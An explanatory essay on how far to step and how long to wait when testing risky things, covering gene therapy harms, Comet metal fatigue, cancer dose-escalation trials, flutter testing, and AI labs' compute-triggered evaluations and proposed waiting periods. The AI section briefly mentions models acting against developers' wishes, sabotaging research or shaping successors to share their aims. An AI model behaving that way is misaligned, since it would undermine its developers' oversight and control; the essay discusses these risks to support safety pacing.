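Gene therapy usually uses a modified virus, called a vector, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. From 1999, doctors in Paris and later London treated 20 boys with SCID-X1, an inherited immune deficiency that usually kills in infancy without treatment. They took out bone marrow cells, added the missing gene with a vector that inserts itself into their DNA, and returned the cells. Most of the boys gained a working immune system within months. At least five developed leukaemia two to almost six years after treatment, and one died.

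In most of these cases, the vector had inserted itself near the LMO2 gene and switched it on permanently. Virologists already knew that related viruses could cause leukaemia in animals this way, but they expected it to be very rare with vectors that cannot multiply. If researchers had waited several months between patients, they would have seen only the benefit.

CAR-T therapy, in which doctors engineer a patient's own T cells to attack a cancer, raises a similar concern. In November 2023, FDA announced that it was investigating more than 20 cases of T-cell cancer in treated patients, according to Phillips's *Understanding the Risk of Second Cancers After CAR T-Cell Therapy*. BioSpace's *FDA Reveals More Details on 22 CAR-T Secondary Cancer Cases* reports 22 cases by the end of that year, out of more than 27,000 US doses. An FDA official told MDedge that the agency had 28 reports by 9 February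 2024.

Twenty-two cases in 27,000 doses is about 0.08%. A pooled analysis in AACR's *New Perspectives on the Risk of Secondary Cancers After CAR T-cell Therapy* found five T-cell cancers among 5,517 patients, or about 0.09%. The patients also had 321 other second cancers, but the overall rate was similar to that after other treatments. Half of the studies followed patients for less than 21.7 months, so they would have missed most cancers with the delay seen in SCID-X1. Small trials could also miss the harm because it is rare. At a rate of 0.09%, there would be a 91% chance of no cases in a trial of 100 patients, even if every case appeared before the trial ended.

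Many newer gene therapies use adeno-associated virus (AAV), which mostly stays outside the chromosomes and so should carry less risk of cancer. In May, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) reported a brain tumour in a child four years after AAV treatment for Hurler syndrome, an inherited metabolic disease. The tumour cells contained fragments of the vector, and surgeons were able to remove the tumour. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) describes masses on the spines of five patients who had received Regenxbio's treatment for the related Hunter syndrome. The company considers the masses likely benign.

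Gene therapy can also kill within days. In September 2025 a girl under four became the first person to receive CAP-002, an AAV therapy for a severe brain disorder. According to 虎嗅网's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), a Chinese news account of the medical case report, her dose was about half the highest tested in animals. She was flushed, vomiting and drowsy within 24 hours of the infusion and died about 65 hours after it, with leaking blood vessels and a swollen brain.

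Two other children died within about two weeks of treatment. Fierce Biotech's *ASGCT* reports that a girl received 3 × 10^15 copies of the vector NGN-401 on 5 November 2024 and died on 20 November. 虎嗅网's *自闭症基因治疗，距离真正能用还有多远？* (2026) reports that a six-year-old girl in China had a treatment in March 2025 that edited a gene in her brain, and died seven days later.

| Treatment | Harm | Time after treatment |
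|---|---|---|
| CAP-002 | Fatal brain swelling | 65 hours |
| Gene editing in the brain | Fatal immune reaction | 7 days |
| NGN-401 | Fatal organ failure | 15 days |
| SCID-X1 gene therapy | Leukaemia | 2 to almost 6 years |
| AAV therapy for Hurler syndrome | Brain tumour | 4 years |
| AAV therapy for Hunter syndrome | Spinal masses | About 3 to 6 years |

The longest delay is about 800 times the shortest. Staggering patients by several weeks would protect later patients from only the first three harms in the table.

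### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up near Elba after about 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets for ten weeks while engineers made dozens of changes to guard against fire and other suspected causes. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples after about 900 flights.

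The cause was metal fatigue. The cabin skin stretched each time the aircraft climbed and relaxed when it descended, and small cracks near the corners of openings in the skin grew with each flight until one spread rapidly. No single flight put much more stress on the cabin than the one before. Each fuselage had passed a test at about a third more than its normal pressure, so raising the pressure in steps up to the working level would not have revealed the problem.

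Nor could the ten-week pause have revealed the problem. Fatigue advances with use, and a parked aircraft makes no flights.

### Early biological markers

One alternative to waiting for harm is to measure something that changes before it. In flight testing, for example, changes in damping can warn of flutter. A useful marker has to be part of the process that leads to harm, or at least change along with that process, and it has to change early enough for stopping to help.

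Doctors usually watch for liver damage by measuring ALT, an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells. But in hepatitis B, ALT can also rise when the immune system destroys infected cells, which is a good sign. In the first NIH trial, ALT rose in eight of the nine patients whose virus became undetectable. After long discussions with FDA and Lilly, the investigators left ALT out of the 1993 rules for reducing the dose so that they would not stop a treatment that was working.

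A rule based on ALT would probably have failed anyway. In the seven patients with liver failure, ALT rose on average to less than twice its starting level. The man who died on 16 July had an ALT of 59 when he stopped the drug, down from about 140 before treatment. ALT fell or stayed low in three patients with milder toxicity, but biopsies later found fat in their livers. Bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, rose more than tenfold in the seven worst cases, but in most of them it was still normal when treatment stopped.

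A marker of mitochondrial damage might have helped investigators, and there was some reason to look for one. A 1991 paper by Chen, Vazquez-Padua and Cheng, listed by the Institute of Medicine, covered how related HIV drugs affected mitochondrial DNA and what this implied for delayed toxicity. Choosing the right measurement would still have been hard. In later laboratory work, fialuridine raised lactic acid in cells at doses and durations that did not stop them from copying mitochondrial DNA, so a short test of copying alone could have missed the toxicity.

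When a vector inserts into DNA, laboratories can use the insertion sites to track each treated cell's descendants. If one cell's descendants start to take over the blood, doctors have a possible warning before leukaemia develops. But some of these cell families grow for years without causing illness, so it is hard to know when to act. Even after a cancer appears, its origin can be unclear. In the pooled CAR-T studies, laboratories tested three of the five T-cell cancers for the engineered gene and found it in one. AJMC reports that sequencing of 19 T-cell cancers after two other CAR-T products did not establish whether the therapy had caused them.

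A marker also fails if nobody acts on it. *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that preclinical safety tests of the Chinese treatment had found liver and kidney damage, which experts say the team should have investigated further.

### Accelerated testing

Engineers can find fatigue early because most of a flight adds little to it. The damage comes from changes in load, so a test rig can leave out the hours of steady cruising. An airliner that makes six flights a day needs 20 years to make 43,800. A rig that applies the loads of one flight every five minutes, day and night, needs about five months. (Inspections and more complicated loads make real tests slower.)

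After the second Comet accident, the Royal Aircraft Establishment put a Comet fuselage in a water tank at Farnborough. Engineers pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight, while jacks bent the wings. The aircraft had already made about 1,230 flights in well over a year of service. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 1,830 more flights, which the test completed within weeks.

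To combine loads of different sizes, engineers often use Miner's rule. If a load would break a part after N repetitions, n repetitions use up n/N of its life, and the part should fail when the fractions add up to 1:

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1

Suppose a part would last 60,000 smooth flights or 6,000 rough ones. After 20,000 smooth flights and 2,000 rough ones, each type has used up a third of the part's life, leaving a third. This calculation assumes that the order of the flights makes no difference.

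De Havilland's own test was misleading because the order of tests matters. Before the accidents, a section of Comet cabin had failed only after about 18,000 pressure cycles, 14 times the number of flights the first lost aircraft had made. But engineers had already used that section for strength tests at up to twice the normal pressure. The overload permanently stretched the metal around the openings, leaving it compressed once the pressure was released. This slowed the growth of cracks in the test section, but not in the cabins that carried passengers.

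Accelerated testing also misses damage that depends on age. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof after nearly 90,000 flights. Years of corrosion and failing adhesive had weakened the joints where fatigue cracks grew. A few months of pressure cycles in a dry building would not reproduce that weakening.

Drug researchers can't skip the hours when nothing happens, so they usually try to save time by giving animals much higher doses. This assumes that a high dose for a short time causes the same harm as a low dose for a long time, and that the animal responds as a person would. Neither assumption held for fialuridine. Before the 1993 trial, dogs took 12 times the higher human dose for 90 days without significant abnormalities. After the trial, according to the Institute of Medicine, Lilly gave rats more than 1,000 times the human dose for ten weeks, and all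 of them survived with no significant rise in ALT.

Woodchucks, which carry a virus similar to hepatitis B, proved much more sensitive. In a 28-day study that finished a week after the fatal trial began, two treated animals had fat in their livers, but so did one on placebo. Researchers ran a 12-week study the following year and found no effects after four weeks, but by eight weeks the treated animals were losing weight. All of them died or had to be put down 78 to 111 days after their first dose. Their illness resembled the one in people but took about as long to appear, so the test would have saved no time.

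A later test revealed the harm sooner. In *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014) replaced most of the liver cells in mice with human ones. At 400 milligrams per kilogram a day, these mice were lethargic by the third day, while mice with ordinary livers tolerated the same dose for two weeks. Even at 2.5 milligrams, ten times the higher human dose, ALT and lactic acid rose within 14 days. However, Xu and colleagues already knew that fialuridine was toxic to people when they designed the test. The high dose also changed the illness, since ALT in the sick mice was 11 times that of the controls but had barely risen in the dying patients.

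Researchers can also examine animals too late to detect a harm. In the original safety tests of CAP-002, monkeys received about twice the girl's dose, and researchers found nothing relevant when they examined the animals months later. After her death, they repeated the work with a higher dose and different preventive medicines, and examined the brains on the third day. They found local swelling, and one monkey died. Because they changed three things at once, nobody can say which change exposed the problem, but an examination months later would miss swelling that appears and subsides within weeks.

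### Exposure limits and long follow-up

If a team can't find out in advance whether long exposure is safe, it can limit exposure and keep watching. US rules for large airliners combine such a limit with accelerated testing. A manufacturer may put a new type into service before its fatigue test is complete, but no aircraft may exceed half the number of flight cycles the test airframe has completed so far.

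The margin allows for differences between aircraft, but it can still be too small. The Comet in the tank failed after about 3,060 flights in all. A limit of half that number would have been 1,530 flights, and both lost aircraft had flown fewer.

A limit on total exposure is also reliable only if the total determines the harm. In the 1993 fialuridine trial, length of treatment seems to have mattered as well as the total, so a limit on weeks of use would have protected people better. Xu and colleagues note that the patients who took no more than 200 milligrams in all showed no toxicity, while those with liver failure had taken between 551 and 1,753 milligrams. But one of the men who died had taken 1,353 milligrams in 28 days in the earlier trial, with only mild nausea and muscle cramps. A limit based on his first course would have allowed more than twice the 551 milligrams that killed a woman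 who took it over roughly two to three months.

Most gene therapies are given once, so sponsors rely on follow-up to find delayed harm. FDA's *Long Term Follow-up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) recommends 15 years of follow-up for the highest-risk products, such as vectors that insert into DNA. RAPS's *Regulation of Regenerative Medicines* summarises the schedule as annual examinations for at least the first five years, then yearly questions, in person or by questionnaire, for the next ten. For AAV, the period is up to five years, according to Mondaq.

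Such a schedule could miss harm like the spinal masses in the Hunter syndrome trial. Investigators found them on scans about three to six years after treatment, and none of the five patients had symptoms. A five-year programme would miss a mass that developed in the sixth year, and a questionnaire wouldn't detect one that caused no symptoms.

Long follow-up also depends on patients staying in touch. If 10% of the remaining patients drop out each year, 59% are left after five years and 21% after 15. Pink Sheet's *Shorter Gene Therapy Postmarket Studies ‘On The Table’* reports complaints about the burden of 15 years of follow-up and says that FDA was considering more efficient methods. Voluntary reports from doctors are cheaper, but AJMC says that FDA's database of them suffers from duplicates, missing information and uneven reporting. The database also does not record how many people received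 each product, so nobody can calculate a rate from it alone.

Even perfect follow-up helps mainly people who have not yet had the treatment. If doctors treat 1,000 people a year and a harm takes four years to appear, 4,000 people will have had the treatment by the time of the first case. Limiting treatment to 100 people a year would reduce that to 400, but would also make a rare harm harder to find. At the 0.09% rate of T-cell cancer in the CAR-T studies, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 70% among 400 people, compared with 3% among 4,000.

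## The cost of small steps and long waits

Limited exposure and long follow-up protect people from late harm, but they also postpone whatever good a drug or aircraft can do. A simple model shows how quickly the time adds up:

duration ≈ number of steps × (recruitment + observation + review)

If a team has to multiply exposure by R and each step multiplies it by r, it needs ln R / ln r steps. Covering a hundredfold range takes 7 doublings or about 16 steps of 33%. With 28 days of observation per step, that is about 200 days for the doublings or 450 days for the 33% steps, not counting time for recruitment and review.

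If each cohort also takes 28 days to recruit and a week to review, each step takes 63 days. The last column shows how far above the highest safe dose the first unsafe dose could be.

| Size of step | Steps for a hundredfold range | Days of observation | Total days | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 196 | 441 | 100% |
| 40% | 14 | 392 | 882 | 40% |
| 33% | 16 | 448 | 1,008 | 33% |
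| 20% | 25 | 700 | 1,575 | 20% |
| 10% | 48 | 1,344 | 3,024 | 10% |

Switching from doublings to 33% steps adds about a year and a half and cuts the largest overshoot by 67 percentage points. Going down to 10% steps adds another five and a half years but cuts the overshoot by only a further 23 points.

A longer observation window has a similar effect. With 84 days of observation, each step takes 119 days, so 7 doublings take 833 days and 16 steps of 33% take 1,904 days. Doublings with the long window finish sooner than 33% steps with the short one. A team with less than three years has time for small steps or long waits, but not both. Small steps are the better choice if toxicity rises steeply with dose, and long waits are better if it appears late.

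The easiest way to save time is to narrow the range of doses to be tested. Starting ten times higher saves about eight steps of 33%, if the higher dose is safe. Rubinstein and Simon report that first trials in children usually begin at 80% of the dose that adults tolerate, partly so that fewer children receive too low a dose. First trials in adults rarely have such a good guide to the starting dose.

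### How long cancer trials take

*Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed 465 phase I trials that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. Most used the 3+3 rule. The median trial treated 24 patients and took just over four years (1,517 days) to complete.

Twenty-four patients in cohorts of three make eight cohorts. Eight 28-day windows total 224 days, about 15% of the median trial's length of about four years. Halving the window would therefore save less than four months, while removing a cohort also saves its recruitment and review time. Dividing the whole trial by eight gives about 190 days per cohort, but this probably overestimates the time one extra cohort adds, because part of the trial is spent treating and following patients after escalation has ended.

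Trials are longest when investigators start far below the limit. In simulations by Simon and colleagues, the standard design needed an average of more than 55 patients under six of the 20 sets of trial conditions. The first trial of imatinib, a targeted leukaemia drug, tested 14 dose levels in 83 patients, according to Le Tourneau and colleagues. Its investigators stopped because of data on drug concentrations, not because they had reached a toxic dose.

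### Patients who receive too little

Most people who join a phase I cancer trial have run out of standard treatments and hope that the new drug will help. *Design and results of phase I cancer clinical trials* (Smith, Lee and colleagues, 1996) reviewed all 23 phase I trials that the MD Anderson Cancer Center published over three years. Only 26% of the 610 patients received a dose within 10% of the one eventually recommended. Another 35% received less than half the recommended dose or took part in a trial that never produced one. Rubinstein and Simon put the share of patients who received less than half the tolerated dose at 23%.

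All 23 trials used the standard design. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* also criticizes 3+3 because it leaves more people on ineffective doses when the tolerated dose turns out to be much higher than expected. Most phase I cancer trials still use the standard design, although Rubinstein and Simon report that by 1998 everyone at a colloquium on trial design said they no longer used it routinely.

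How much these patients lose depends on whether a higher dose would have worked better. *Relationship Between Response and Dose in Published, Contemporary Phase I Oncology Trials* (Hazim, Mills and colleagues, 2020) collected results by dose for 2,506 patients in 93 trials. A response means the cancer shrank substantially or disappeared.

| Dose as a share of the recommended dose | All drugs | Targeted antibodies | Other targeted inhibitors | Immunotherapy |
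|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 12% | 5% | 21% | 19% |
| 41–80% | 17% | 13% | 23% | 19% |
| 81–120% | 23% | 23% | 24% | 23% |
| More than 120% | 29% | 15% | 34% | 40% (2 of 5 patients) |

Across all drugs, patients near the recommended dose were almost twice as likely to respond as those at the lowest doses. But much of this difference came from the antibodies. For the other targeted inhibitors, which about half of the patients received, the response rate barely changed until the dose exceeded the recommended one.

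The comparison isn't randomised either. Investigators often add patients at the recommended dose once a drug looks promising, and may choose people whose cancers seem likely to respond. These expansion cohorts inflate overall response rates, according to *Phase I trials and therapeutic intent in the age of precision oncology*. They could also make the recommended dose look better than lower ones.

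Older data show a clear difference between chemotherapy and targeted drugs in how dose relates to outcome. *Dose-response relationship in phase I clinical trials* (García, Olmos and colleagues, 2014) covers 1,182 patients at 14 European institutions. Patients who responded to chemotherapy had received a median of 92% of the maximum tolerated dose, compared with 50% for those who responded to targeted drugs. Higher doses of chemotherapy went with longer survival, but patients on targeted drugs lived longest at 40–80% of the maximum.

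Jain, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Phase I oncology studies*, also found no disadvantage at low doses among 683 patients, nearly all on targeted drugs. After three months, 33% of patients who had started on no more than a quarter of the tolerated dose were still on treatment, compared with 25% of those on at least three quarters. That difference could be due to chance. (With few responses at any dose, studies like these could also miss a modest benefit from higher doses.)

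So under-treatment is a drawback of small steps for chemotherapy and some antibodies. For many targeted drugs, the main drawbacks are that the trial takes longer and needs more patients.

### Deaths from treatment

Of the 13,847 patients in Chihara's trials, 93 (0.7%) died from side effects that investigators considered at least possibly due to treatment, or one death for every five trials. The death rate did not change significantly over the two decades, while the response rate rose from 9.6% to 18.0%. Among patients on drug combinations, 15.8% responded, compared with 3.5% of those on a single drug.

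Not all of these deaths resulted from steps that were too large. Some patients were frail, and those with low levels of the blood protein albumin were about two and a half times as likely to die from treatment. Chihara and colleagues say that first-in-human trials are underrepresented in their data, so their death rate may not apply to completely new drugs. The death rate was twice as high, at 1.4%, in the accelerated titration trials that Dancey and colleagues reviewed, but the drugs and patients differed.

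If 23% of the patients in a 24-person trial receive less than half the tolerated dose, five or six people are underdosed. If this lowers each person's chance of responding by 11 percentage points, the difference in Hazim's data between the lowest doses and those near the recommended one, the trial loses roughly 0.6 responses on average, compared with 0.2 deaths from treatment.

This doesn't mean that under-treatment is three times as bad, because the median response in Hazim's trials lasted 3.3 months and a treatment death can shorten a life by more than that. But even for people inside the trial, caution does enough harm to matter.

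### Clearing a flight envelope

The main drawback of caution in flight testing is that it takes more flights and more of engineers' time. Lind attributes the "dramatic time and costs" of flutter testing to the danger of unpredicted instability. NASA's small test wing averaged only about four test points per flight.

Kehoe counts 489 shaker sweeps for the F-14, 264 for the Gulfstream II ER business jet and 177 for the Gulfstream III. Testers of the F-15 fighter made 132 sweeps and 156 dwells, in which they shook the aircraft at a single frequency. Each F-15 sweep lasted between 45 and 200 seconds, so the sweeps took about two to seven hours in total. Reaching test points and analysing data take up most of a programme, and that time also grows with the number of points.

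Smaller steps add especially many tests when a team has to explore more than one quantity. Testing eight Mach numbers at each of three altitudes takes 24 test points. Halving the steps in both Mach number and altitude would roughly quadruple that number, and a fighter may need separate tests for different combinations of weapons and fuel tanks.

Faster analysis has saved less time than engineers hoped. Most participants at a 1975 symposium agreed that computers had made testing faster, but Kehoe reports that collecting the data took nearly as long as before. Most teams still had to hold the aircraft steady at each test point while they shook it, which Kehoe calls "extremely time consuming".

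Testers of the P6M flying boat in the 1950s tried to avoid special test points by letting natural turbulence shake the aircraft and using data from every minute of flight. This method needs no shaker, but turbulence is often too weak. On the B-58 bomber, good data required at least three to four times as much excitation as turbulence provided. In tests on an F-16XL, weak excitation gave damping readings that were scattered and, on average, too low. Low readings can lead testers to stop too early, and looking for rougher air takes flight time.

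Test teams accept losing weeks to small steps and long waits because flutter can destroy an aircraft. Germany lost several aircraft, including a Junkers JU90, during flutter tests in the 1930s. In November 1941, a Cessna AT-8 narrowly escaped destructive flutter during a US test. Later surveys counted 21 cases of control-surface flutter near the speed of sound between 1947 and 1956, along with 11 cases of flutter in the small tabs that move control surfaces on military aircraft. Many of these cases did not destroy the aircraft, but a crew that flies a few knots past the flutter limit may have only seconds to slow down.

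### Who bears each cost

Escalating too fast harms people the team knows, such as the patients in the current cohort or the flight crew. When a drug trial escalates too slowly, early patients get too little of the drug and people outside the trial wait longer for it. In aviation, delay mostly hurts the manufacturer and its customers.

Suppose a drug would eventually help 1,000 patients a year. Using 33% steps instead of doublings adds 567 days in the model above, so about 1,550 patients would miss out on it. If only one in 20 drugs that enter trials succeeds, the average is about 78 patients per trial. This assumes that the whole delay carries through to approval, and the number will be smaller if manufacturing or later trials are the bottleneck. Even so, the harm to people outside the trial could be far larger than the harm to those inside.

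People harmed by slow escalation rarely influence how fast a trial proceeds. A death from the drug leads to an inquiry, and colleagues can identify the dose that caused it. Nobody can say which patient would have lived if a trial had finished 18 months earlier, so investigators and regulators have more reason to fear a large step than a slow schedule. Extra caution is also ethically justified because the team directly causes the harm of an overdose, and participants in healthy-volunteer trials get no medical benefit to offset it.

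Overshooting is also harder to correct than undershooting. A team whose steps are too small can take a larger one next time, but lowering the dose after too large a step only protects later patients. It can't undo organ failure in a patient already dosed, just as a more cautious plan can't bring back a crew killed in a test flight.

Delay can also be fatal for a very sick patient. In Chihara's trials, 1,111 patients (8%) died during treatment from any cause, about 12 times as many as died from the drugs' side effects. In Hazim's larger set of trials, the median time before a patient's cancer grew or the patient died was 4.2 months. If each step takes 63 days, that allows only two increases, so a patient who starts near the lowest dose has little chance of still being in the trial when the dose becomes useful.

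Raising the dose during each patient's own treatment helps keep patients from staying on doses that are too low. Le Tourneau and colleagues report that every patient in the first trial of the chemotherapy drug ixabepilone eventually received the recommended dose. But they warn that this approach can hide cumulative harm, because it makes it harder to tell whether a side effect came from the latest dose or from all the earlier ones.

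### When smaller steps stop helping

A smaller step is safer for the next person who takes it, but a whole trial made of smaller steps can harm more people. The 3+3 rule shows why. If a dose causes dose-limiting toxicity in a share p of patients, the chance that the trial passes that level is

(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^5

The first term is the chance that none of three patients has a toxicity, and the second is the chance that one does and the next three do not.

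Suppose the right dose has a 20% toxicity rate, the trial starts at about a hundredth of that dose, and each doubling of the dose quadruples the odds of toxicity. The table covers the trial until escalation stops and excludes any patients added afterwards to confirm the chosen dose.

| Steps | Chance of stopping before the right dose | Patients treated | Patients with dose-limiting toxicity | Patients given a dose that harms at least half |
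|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 4% | 29 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 33% | 21% | 57 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 62% | 148 | 4.0 | Almost none |
| Five doublings, then 33% | 21% | 36 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

With 10% steps, the trial treats five times as many patients as with doublings and harms more of them, yet it usually stops too early. This happens because each of the many levels where toxicity is already between 5% and 20% adds another chance of a false alarm. Designs that combine results from all dose levels are less likely to stop too early, because two unlucky cases at one level are not enough to stop the trial.

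However, doublings give about three patients a dose that harms at least half of the people who take it, and toxicity at such doses is likely to be more severe. Steps of 33% nearly eliminate this risk and add only 0.3 patients with dose-limiting toxicity. Their advantage is larger when the dose-toxicity curve is steeper. If each doubling multiplied the odds of toxicity by 16, the first dose above the right one would harm 80% of patients after a doubling and 44% after a 33% step.

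The schedule in the last row combines the advantages of both by doubling the dose far from the limit and using smaller steps near it, which is the idea behind accelerated titration. It needs about 20 fewer patients than constant 33% steps, but only if the limit is where investigators expect it.

Very fine steps are also pointless because patients clear a drug at different rates, and the same patient may react differently from one course to the next. Simon and colleagues therefore consider it usually unrealistic to estimate the dose that produces a given effect more precisely than to within 40%. With that much variation, 100 milligrams in one patient may be equivalent to 140 in another, a larger difference than a 10% increase in dose.

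Investigators also learn little from a small step about how toxicity is changing. On the curve above, a 33% step raises toxicity from 10% to 16%, and detecting that rise by the usual statistical standards takes about 430 patients at each dose. Doubling the dose raises toxicity to 31%, which takes about 55 patients at each dose to detect. A cohort of three is too small to detect either rise, so a long series of small steps can look like careful measurement when chance decides most of the results.

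Measurement noise causes the same problem in flight. Lind found much more noise in the test wing's data during flight than on the ground, possibly from turbulence and engine vibration. Suppose damping falls by one percentage point over 50 knots and each reading has a typical error of half a point. About two readings at each speed are enough to detect the change over a 50-knot step. A 10-knot step changes damping by only 0.2 points, so detecting it takes about 50 readings at each speed. Engineers can still use closely spaced readings by fitting a line through many of them, but they learn almost nothing from any single step about whether the next one is safe.

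## Step limits and waiting periods between AI models

In AI development, the closest equivalent to a dose is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Better algorithms get more out of the same calculation, so companies often use effective compute, which is the amount of calculation older methods would have needed to match the model. In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers planned to test for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had risen by a set multiple. Several proposals from 2026 instead set a period during which a new model may not help build the next one.

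### Tests after a set multiple of compute

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It also called for tests every three months, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools can add abilities without another large run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests after every twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

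The pace of progress determines how often such a rule leads to a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses an example in which compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At double that rate, it would rise 81-fold in a year.

| Multiple that triggers a test | Tests in a hundredfold increase | Months between tests at 9× a year | Months between tests at 81× a year |
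|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (OpenAI) | 6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 (Anthropic) | 3 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 (Google DeepMind) | 2 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

A compute trigger keeps steps the same size when progress speeds up, whereas steps set by a calendar trigger get larger. Three months covers a 1.7-fold increase at the slower pace and a threefold increase at the faster one.

These multiples are much larger than the 33% steps of a cancer trial, but the comparison means little because nobody has a dose-toxicity curve for AI that shows how steeply danger rises with compute. The triggers also did not cap the size of a model. A company could train one with 100 times the effective compute of its last, provided it tested along the way. Anthropic did commit to pausing training before a model's abilities outstripped its safeguards, so its rule worked more like a series of test points within a single test flight.

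In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which quotes OpenAI's twofold rule, Mowshowitz argued that the biggest danger was a sudden jump in ability, because people would fail to see it coming in exactly the cases that mattered most. Testing at every doubling detects a jump only after it has happened, but it still helps if the company can stop before anyone uses the model.

The companies have since loosened or replaced these triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold figure but extended the calendar interval to six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The 2026 version relies on capability thresholds and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold. Google DeepMind said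 in its 2025 revision that it intended to test its most powerful models regularly.

Anthropic would consider one of its current thresholds met if AI abilities were improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and automation were a plausible cause of much of the increase. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that study. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

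Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of ability. In November 2026 it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this release added about four months of average progress. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied the record. A rule that counts releases would treat these two steps as equal.

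### How long testers have had

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023, while some had less than a week with a later model, o3. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is a single anonymous account that does not name the capabilities, and testers in 2022 were still working out what to look for.

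*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August. METR's active work took three weeks, and it shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them before the release.

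The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI states that at least 20 business days for evaluation is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, states that the same amount of time is often necessary for substantially new systems. Twenty business days is about four weeks, so METR's access to GPT-5 was roughly long enough.

Testing just before release may still come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that, before a model is released, staff can misuse it, someone can steal it, and it can act against its developers' wishes. METR therefore wants companies to test earlier in development. This matters more as internal models pull ahead of public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used METR's data on Anthropic from late February to late September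 2026 and found that the models employees were using led the public ones by an average of about five points on a version of the capability index. If the two scales are comparable, that is about as large as Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record.

### Proposed waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of later ones. The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The restriction would apply only to capability research, so safety work could use the new model from the start.

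Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security teams can use the model during that time, and that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait, and that it has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay.

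"After training" is a loose starting point for a waiting period, because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. Anna Wang (2026) suggests a stricter one in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short code computed from its contents. Nobody in the company could use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90.

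Wang's rule would let the developer continue training the checkpoint during the wait. A ban on further training would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let better algorithms accumulate unused, which would make the jump larger when training resumed. In an emergency, such as a model already causing damage, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for use only in responding to the emergency.

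The longest proposed waiting period comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies should conduct AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

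| Proposal | Length | Start of the wait | What the company may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | End of training | Use the model to improve later models' capabilities |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | End of training | The same |
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Registration of the checkpoint | Use it internally, except for safety testing |
| AI Futures Project | Perhaps 9 months | End of training | Use the model for AI research |

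All four control the time between steps but let the developer decide how much stronger to make the next model.

### Estimated delays

In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development to test whether the waiting period would add that much time. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

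The delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. If effective compute grows smoothly at ninefold a year, a model 60 days old trails the newest by a factor of 1.4. At 81-fold a year, the factor is 2.1. A nine-month wait would raise these factors to about 5 and 27.

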